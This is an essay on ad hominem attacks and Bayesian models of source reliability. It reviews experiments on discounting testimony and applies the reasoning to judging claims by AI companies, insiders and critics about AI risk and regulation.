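If a lawyer attacks a witness by revealing their bad character in breach of the rules of evidence, the judge may direct the jury to ignore the attack. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, compare these rules to the rules of a critical discussion. On their reading of pragma-dialectics, an attack that breaks a rule should leave belief in the conclusion unchanged.

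Another version of the Dutch experiment measured changes in belief instead of reasonableness, and the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results. They report that pragma-dialectics cannot explain the results and that people are extremely sensitive to whether an attack is relevant as evidence. They infer that jurors are very unlikely to be able to suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to.

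The inference is plausible, but an experiment on everyday argument doesn't establish it. Ordinary speakers rarely hear anyone state the freedom rule, whereas a judge gives jurors an explicit order and may explain why. A juror might also keep distrusting the witness but try to reach a verdict without relying on that distrust. To find out whether jurors can do this, researchers would have to measure verdicts as well as beliefs.

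Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2016) asked 239 professional judges in Sweden and 372 lay judges how relevant an eyewitness's previous conviction was to his credibility. They tested whether giving reasons for and against would reduce bias. It helped the professional judges slightly but had a negative effect among the lay judges, so careful reflection is not a dependable way to stop people giving a witness's past too much weight.

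### Attacks on scientists and attacks on their evidence

Most people cannot assess a scientific study themselves, so they depend heavily on the scientist's word. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how different criticisms affect belief in scientists' claims. The first experiment had 439 American college students as participants, and the second had 199 adults from across the United States.

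Participants read twelve invented or unfamiliar claims, each credited to a named scientist. In one, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half the claims appeared alone and half came with a criticism. For Martinez, the criticism might be that the study had no control group, that he had fabricated data in it, that he had fabricated data in an earlier paper, that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that his university had very low standards, or that colleagues considered him sloppy. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The table shows how far each criticism moved the average rating away from support.

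| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fraud in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fraud in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor education | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppiness | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms all reduced support, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The last two had no significant effect. These results did not match Barnes and colleagues' predictions that criticism of the study would do more damage than a purely personal attack, and that fraud in the same research would do the most because it discredits both the scientist and the data.

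The Bayesian model can explain both surprises. Participants had no reason to believe the claim except that a scientist had made it. A fatal flaw in the study removes that reason, and so does the discovery that the scientist is a fraud, so a second criticism has nothing left to remove. Barnes and colleagues similarly suggest that one attack may leave little trust for another to erode. But they didn't ask what participants thought of a claim before any scientist had endorsed it, so it is unclear whether support fell back to that level, as the model predicts, or below it.

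Participants weren't obviously irrational to treat a consulting fee as just as damaging as proven fraud. The fee gave Martinez a motive to report this particular result, while fraud in an earlier paper doesn't show which way he would bend the evidence on foot powder. But participants didn't know how often paid consultants get their results wrong. The finding matters in practice because conflict-of-interest charges are easy to make. Barnes and colleagues cite research showing that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege such conflicts in medicine.

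The weak effect of the last two criticisms is harder to explain, since an incompetent scientist is unreliable too. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care less about ability than about integrity. The wording may also explain the weak effect, since an ethics committee had established the fraud, whereas the charge of sloppiness was only what many colleagues felt. A fair comparison would need equally strong evidence for both charges.

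### Asking people how far they trust a source

Some recent work asks participants for their own probability estimates instead of using hand-picked priors. *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025) describes a study in which 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read about a politician running for re-election. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and a second prosecutor later said that he hadn't. The politician was a Democrat, a Republican or of no stated party. Participants estimated how likely the bribe was at each stage and how far they trusted the prosecutor. They also estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to make the accusation if it were true and if it were false. The researchers could then calculate what each person ought to believe given their own assumptions.

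The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the denial brought it back to within 3 points of its starting point. The model implies this for two equally trusted sources. If the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the denial a ratio of 1/4, their product is 1, and belief returns to its starting point. Participants' changes in belief generally followed the Bayesian predictions but were smaller.

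Participants were more likely to rate the accuser as less reliable when the accusation conflicted with their political views, though their ratings recovered after the correction. Sanna and colleagues studied a contradicted claim, not a personal attack, so their results don't show what would have happened if someone had exposed the first prosecutor as corrupt. Their method would suit that question because it would measure how much the exposure lowered trust and whether belief fell by a matching amount.

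### The missing test

None of these experiments let participants check a complete argument. The Dutch students saw a claim with one brief reason, the readers of the energy-drink message couldn't inspect the tests on athletes, and the people who read about Dr. Martinez never saw his data. The experiments therefore concern testimony, or arguments that rest largely on it. They don't test the Bayesian prediction that an attack should matter much less to someone who has verified the argument.

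Researchers could test the Bayesian account directly by telling two groups that a mathematician says 91 is not a prime number. Only the second group would also get the multiplication 7 times 13 to work through. Both groups would then learn that the mathematician has a history of fraud. If the account describes how people think, this news should lower the first group's belief in the claim and have almost no effect on the second group's.

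## Weighing what experts and insiders say about AI

The people who know most about an AI system usually work for the company that sells it, so they are worth listening to but have a motive to slant what they say. A single figure for reliability doesn't distinguish a speaker who lacks knowledge from one who withholds it.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, give expertise and trustworthiness separate probabilities. Expertise is the ability to provide accurate information on the topic, and trustworthiness is the intention to do so. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, illustrate the difference with a carpenter, who knows about wood but not about neurosurgery, and who may still recommend the wrong wood if she has a surplus to sell. With E for "the speaker is an expert"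 and T for "the speaker is trustworthy", the probability that the speaker asserts a true claim is an average over four kinds of speaker:

P(a|C) = P(a|C,E,T)P(E)P(T) + P(a|C,E,not-T)P(E)P(not-T) + P(a|C,not-E,T)P(not-E)P(T) + P(a|C,not-E,not-T)P(not-E)P(not-T)

The same sum with not-C in place of C gives the other half of the likelihood ratio.

In two experiments by Harris and colleagues, participants rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings broadly agreed with the model. Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, then tested the model with real politicians. In the summer of 2015, 252 American voters rated the trustworthiness and expertise of five presidential candidates. They also estimated how likely each of the four kinds of politician would be to support a good policy and a bad one. The table gives their average estimates, with the likelihood ratios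 and beliefs that follow from them.

| Politician | Supports a good policy | Supports a bad policy | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a prior of .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and trustworthy | .80 | .23 | 3.6 | .78 |
| Trustworthy only | .58 | .42 | 1.4 | .58 |
| Expert only | .35 | .60 | 0.6 | .37 |
| Neither | .18 | .71 | 0.25 | .20 |

Participants then judged an unnamed policy after hearing which candidate supported or attacked it. The model accounted for 82 percent of the variation in average beliefs without being adjusted to improve the fit, though it did less well for individuals. The participants, mostly Democrats, rated Donald Trump on average 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. From those averages, the model predicted that his support would lower belief in a policy from .50 to .31, which matched the average belief participants reported.

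On these estimates, attacking a politician's expertise weakens their endorsement much less than attacking their honesty. The first lowers belief from .78 to .58, and the second lowers it to .37. Barnes and colleagues similarly found that a conflict of interest hurt a scientist but a charge of sloppiness hardly did. The bottom two rows are odd, because a dishonest expert should be better at misleading people than a dishonest amateur, yet participants thought the amateur more likely to back a bad policy. Perhaps they weren't really separating the two qualities, and just expected worse policies from politicians they thought worse of.

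### What the speaker stands to gain

The discussion below extends the approach of Harris and colleagues and of Oaksford and Hahn to AI companies, which none of them wrote about. Its probabilities are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a company would call its new model safe with probability .95 if it is safe and .60 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is .95/.60, or about 1.6, so the announcement raises an undecided listener's belief that the model is safe only from .50 to .61. Now suppose the company announces that its model is dangerous, which hurts sales. It would do this with probability .40 if the model is dangerous and .05 if it isn't. The ratio is 8, so the listener's belief that the model is dangerous rises from .50 to .89. The admission is strong evidence because the company would hardly ever invent a danger, even though it would often keep quiet about a real one.

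If a company would nearly always call a safe model safe, its silence gives the listener a reason to worry. On the same numbers, the probability of silence is .05 if the model is safe and .40 if it isn't, so silence lowers the listener's belief that the model is safe from .50 to .11.

People often disagree about whether a claim about AI serves the speaker's interest. A company that warns about its own technology may frighten customers and invite regulation, or it may be advertising how powerful the technology is. Suppose a listener thinks these equally likely, and uses the first pair of probabilities if the warning suits the company and the second if it doesn't. The warning then raises the listener's belief from .50 to about .68, which is closer to the .61 for a convenient warning than to the .89 for an inconvenient one. This is because people make convenient statements more often than inconvenient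 ones, so hearing the warning also raises the probability that it was convenient from 50 to 78 percent.

Someone who accuses a speaker of self-interest therefore also has to show that the speaker would have made the same statement even if it were false. Pointing out a financial interest is not enough, since that interest may favour the opposite statement.

### Surprising claims

Many people find the idea that AI could kill everyone hard to believe, and this affects how far they trust those who say it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a surprising claim lowers trust in its source. Some participants heard a man recommend plenty of fluids for a severe cough, while others heard him recommend valium. In the first experiment on trust, with 131 people, expected claims raised the source's rated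 reliability by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and surprising ones lowered it by 1.1. A repeat with 79 people found the same rise, but the fall was only 0.2 and the result was inconclusive.

The researchers also measured belief in the claims. When the man was a clinical nurse specialist, ratings of the claim rose by about two points. When he was a drug addict, they fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model over the coin-flip model, because in Olsson's model a bad enough source is evidence against what it says. But the drops may not favor Olsson's model, since participants first rated the claim with no source attached and may have assumed that it came from somebody sensible. Learning that it came from an addict would then remove support that the claim had already received.

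The same claim can make some listeners trust a speaker less and others trust the speaker more. Suppose two people both give an AI researcher a reliability of .6 and hear the researcher say that AI is very dangerous. The first had thought this 10 percent likely and the second 70 percent. In the coin-flip model, both should now believe it more, but the first should lower the researcher's reliability to .23 and the second should raise it to .68. The researcher's next warning will hardly change the first listener's belief.

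Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can move apart on identical evidence without reasoning badly. Suppose two undecided listeners hear a departing researcher call AI dangerous and an executive call it safe. One gives the researcher a reliability of .8 and the executive .2, and the other does the reverse. The first ends up 86 percent sure of the danger and the second 14 percent sure. They had to differ about whom to trust to move in opposite directions; different opinions about the danger would not have been enough. Personal attacks that each side hears only about the other side's experts can therefore deepen a disagreement even when every attack is accurate.

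### When insiders agree

A speaker who loses credibility by making a startling claim can regain it if others make the same claim. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, told 100 people that an economist was certain the British stock market would crash within six months. Participants had thought a crash unlikely, and they trusted the economist less after hearing the prediction. Two more economists then made the same prediction, and trust in the first one recovered.

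Participants next learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Belief in the crash fell, and it fell further among those told the school was bad than among those told it was good. A bad school is a reason to doubt each economist separately, so the good school better tests whether people notice that witnesses are not independent. The evidence from the good school is mixed, because in a parallel story about biologists and Norwegian salmon, learning of a shared background lowered belief only when the school was bad.

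Listeners can easily underestimate how much speakers' independence matters. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017), in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, consider speakers who are each right 60 percent of the time. One such speaker raises an undecided listener's confidence in a claim to .60, and a second, independent one raises it to .69. By the same arithmetic, ten who agree would raise it to .98. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are repeating a single opinion they picked up from each other, their agreement raises it only to .62. Ten independent speakers who are each right 60 percent of the time would almost never all agree, so their agreement suggests that they got their opinion from the same place.

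AI researchers move between a handful of companies and read the same papers. Agreement among ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently, though their shared background doesn't make them wrong. The same is true of ten executives who say the risks are under control.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Sometimes the speaker's interests hardly matter. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. OpenAI gains a great deal if its models appear able to do important mathematics. But as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the result is formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every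 step of a proof. The check screens off OpenAI's motives, because Lean would reject a faulty step no matter who submitted it. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but outsiders can do that too. The check doesn't cover OpenAI's account of how its model found the proof, so the company's reliability still matters there.

Arguments about AI policy are rarely this clear-cut. OpenAI had suggested limiting how capable AI models may become and measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding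 success.

A critic could object that Anthropic naturally dislikes a measure proposed by its rival. That may be true, but it barely weakens Kaplan's reasons, because researchers at other companies and universities can test them. They can compare models with similar perplexity to see whether their abilities differ, or try to game the score themselves. A reader who can't follow such tests depends more on Kaplan's judgement, and so has more reason to care about the rivalry. Readers also rely more on Kaplan's word for the figures Kaplan published for Anthropic's own models, and for any implied assurance that there was no good case for perplexity to report.

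### Taking a company's word

In the same month as OpenAI's proof, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic chose the tests and set the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in a result that lets it keep selling the model. Outsiders can read what it publishes about the tests but can't easily repeat them. The judgement is much like the announcement that raised a listener's degree of belief from .50 to .61.

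The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The agreement is some evidence for the judgement, because Mowshowitz might have spotted a bad argument. It is weaker evidence than a second set of tests would be, since a commentator who relies on Anthropic's evidence will share any error in it. The doubt about the tests, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it would apply just as much if Anthropic had no financial interest in the answer.

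Separate tests by an outside evaluator would help the listener more than further detail from Anthropic. If the evaluator's verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4, the listener's confidence would rise from .61 to .86. Doubt about Anthropic's motives is not evidence that its judgement is wrong.

### A researcher resigns

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him on the two companies: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

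The obvious personal attack on Coxon is that he was promoting his employer's product or himself. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Someone who wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic would probably have waited the two months. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years, and Axios presumes that they kept their shares.

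Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so a critic might suggest he wanted to hurt one of its competitors. But he criticized OpenAI too, so this motive explains only part of what he said. Attention is a harder motive to rule out, since his post got more than 115 million views within days. On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said.

His sacrifice is much weaker evidence that he is right. In the terms of Harris and colleagues, it raises his trustworthiness but doesn't change his expertise, which depends on the claim. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. Two current employees supported the main point under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment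 science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 percent, and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Hubinger and Marks were reporting their own fears, so their statements are close to direct observation that insiders are afraid.

Whether AI will kill people is a forecast, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The three are also not independent witnesses, because they all worked at the same company. It has long presented itself as the most concerned about safety, so it is likely to attract people who were already worried. Coxon himself told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. That admission weakens the charge that the companies act irresponsibly more than any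 attack on his character could. It also makes him more believable, because a man trying to damage Anthropic would have left it out.

The strength of an insider's warning as evidence also depends on how the public came to hear it. Suppose a company has a thousand researchers, and that 10 percent of them would be alarmed enough to warn the public if the danger were great and 1 percent if it were small. Finding that a researcher picked at random was alarmed would be strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But the public hears from whoever comes forward, and among a thousand researchers at least one is practically certain to be alarmed either way. The bare fact that somebody has resigned in alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

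This is why it helps to know how many insiders are worried, and out of how many. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. So many signatures are harder to attribute to a few unusual individuals, but people who disagreed had no reason to sign, and someone can want such tools without expecting a catastrophe. Surveys help more because they also include people who aren't campaigning. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems.

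Anyone who discounts Coxon because alarmed people are the ones who resign should also discount a cheerful executive, because the people who reassure the public are a selected group too. Companies choose their spokespeople, and employees who become too worried to continue tend to leave, which partly explains why those who remain are calm. Staff who stay also have money at stake. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at reported valuations of up to about $2 trillion and more than $1 trillion.

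### "Regulatory capture"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

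Part of the case for the plan is testimony. Most listeners can't check Amodei's claim that the danger is serious enough to need a law, and a chief executive who expected the law to hold back competitors might make that claim whether or not it was true. Sacks's charge is a fair reason to give the claim less weight. Support from other leading companies restores little of that weight. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also favoured binding rules to slow development, but OpenAI would benefit too if the rules protected established companies from newcomers.

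Other parts of the case don't depend on Amodei's reliability. Anyone can assess the argument that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product, and distrust of Anthropic makes it stronger. If AI companies put profit before safety, as the charge of capture implies, that is a reason to have outsiders test their models.

Sacks's phrase also contains a claim about the law itself, which is not a personal attack and has to be checked by examining the rules. If they would shut out smaller companies without making anyone safer, they are bad rules, however sincere Amodei may be. Fixed costs such as risk assessments are easier for a rich company to bear, which supports Sacks. But a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would most restrict the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic, and a power to block training would bind Anthropic too. The last two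 provisions weaken the theory that the plan is purely self-serving, though a company might accept some burdens to impose larger ones on its rivals.

Sacks deserves the same scrutiny. An adviser who wanted to keep regulation light would have a reason to call the plan regulatory capture whether or not it was, so an undecided listener should give the label alone very little weight. An analysis of what the rules would cost small and large companies would be better evidence, and it wouldn't matter which side had paid for it if the other side could check the calculations.
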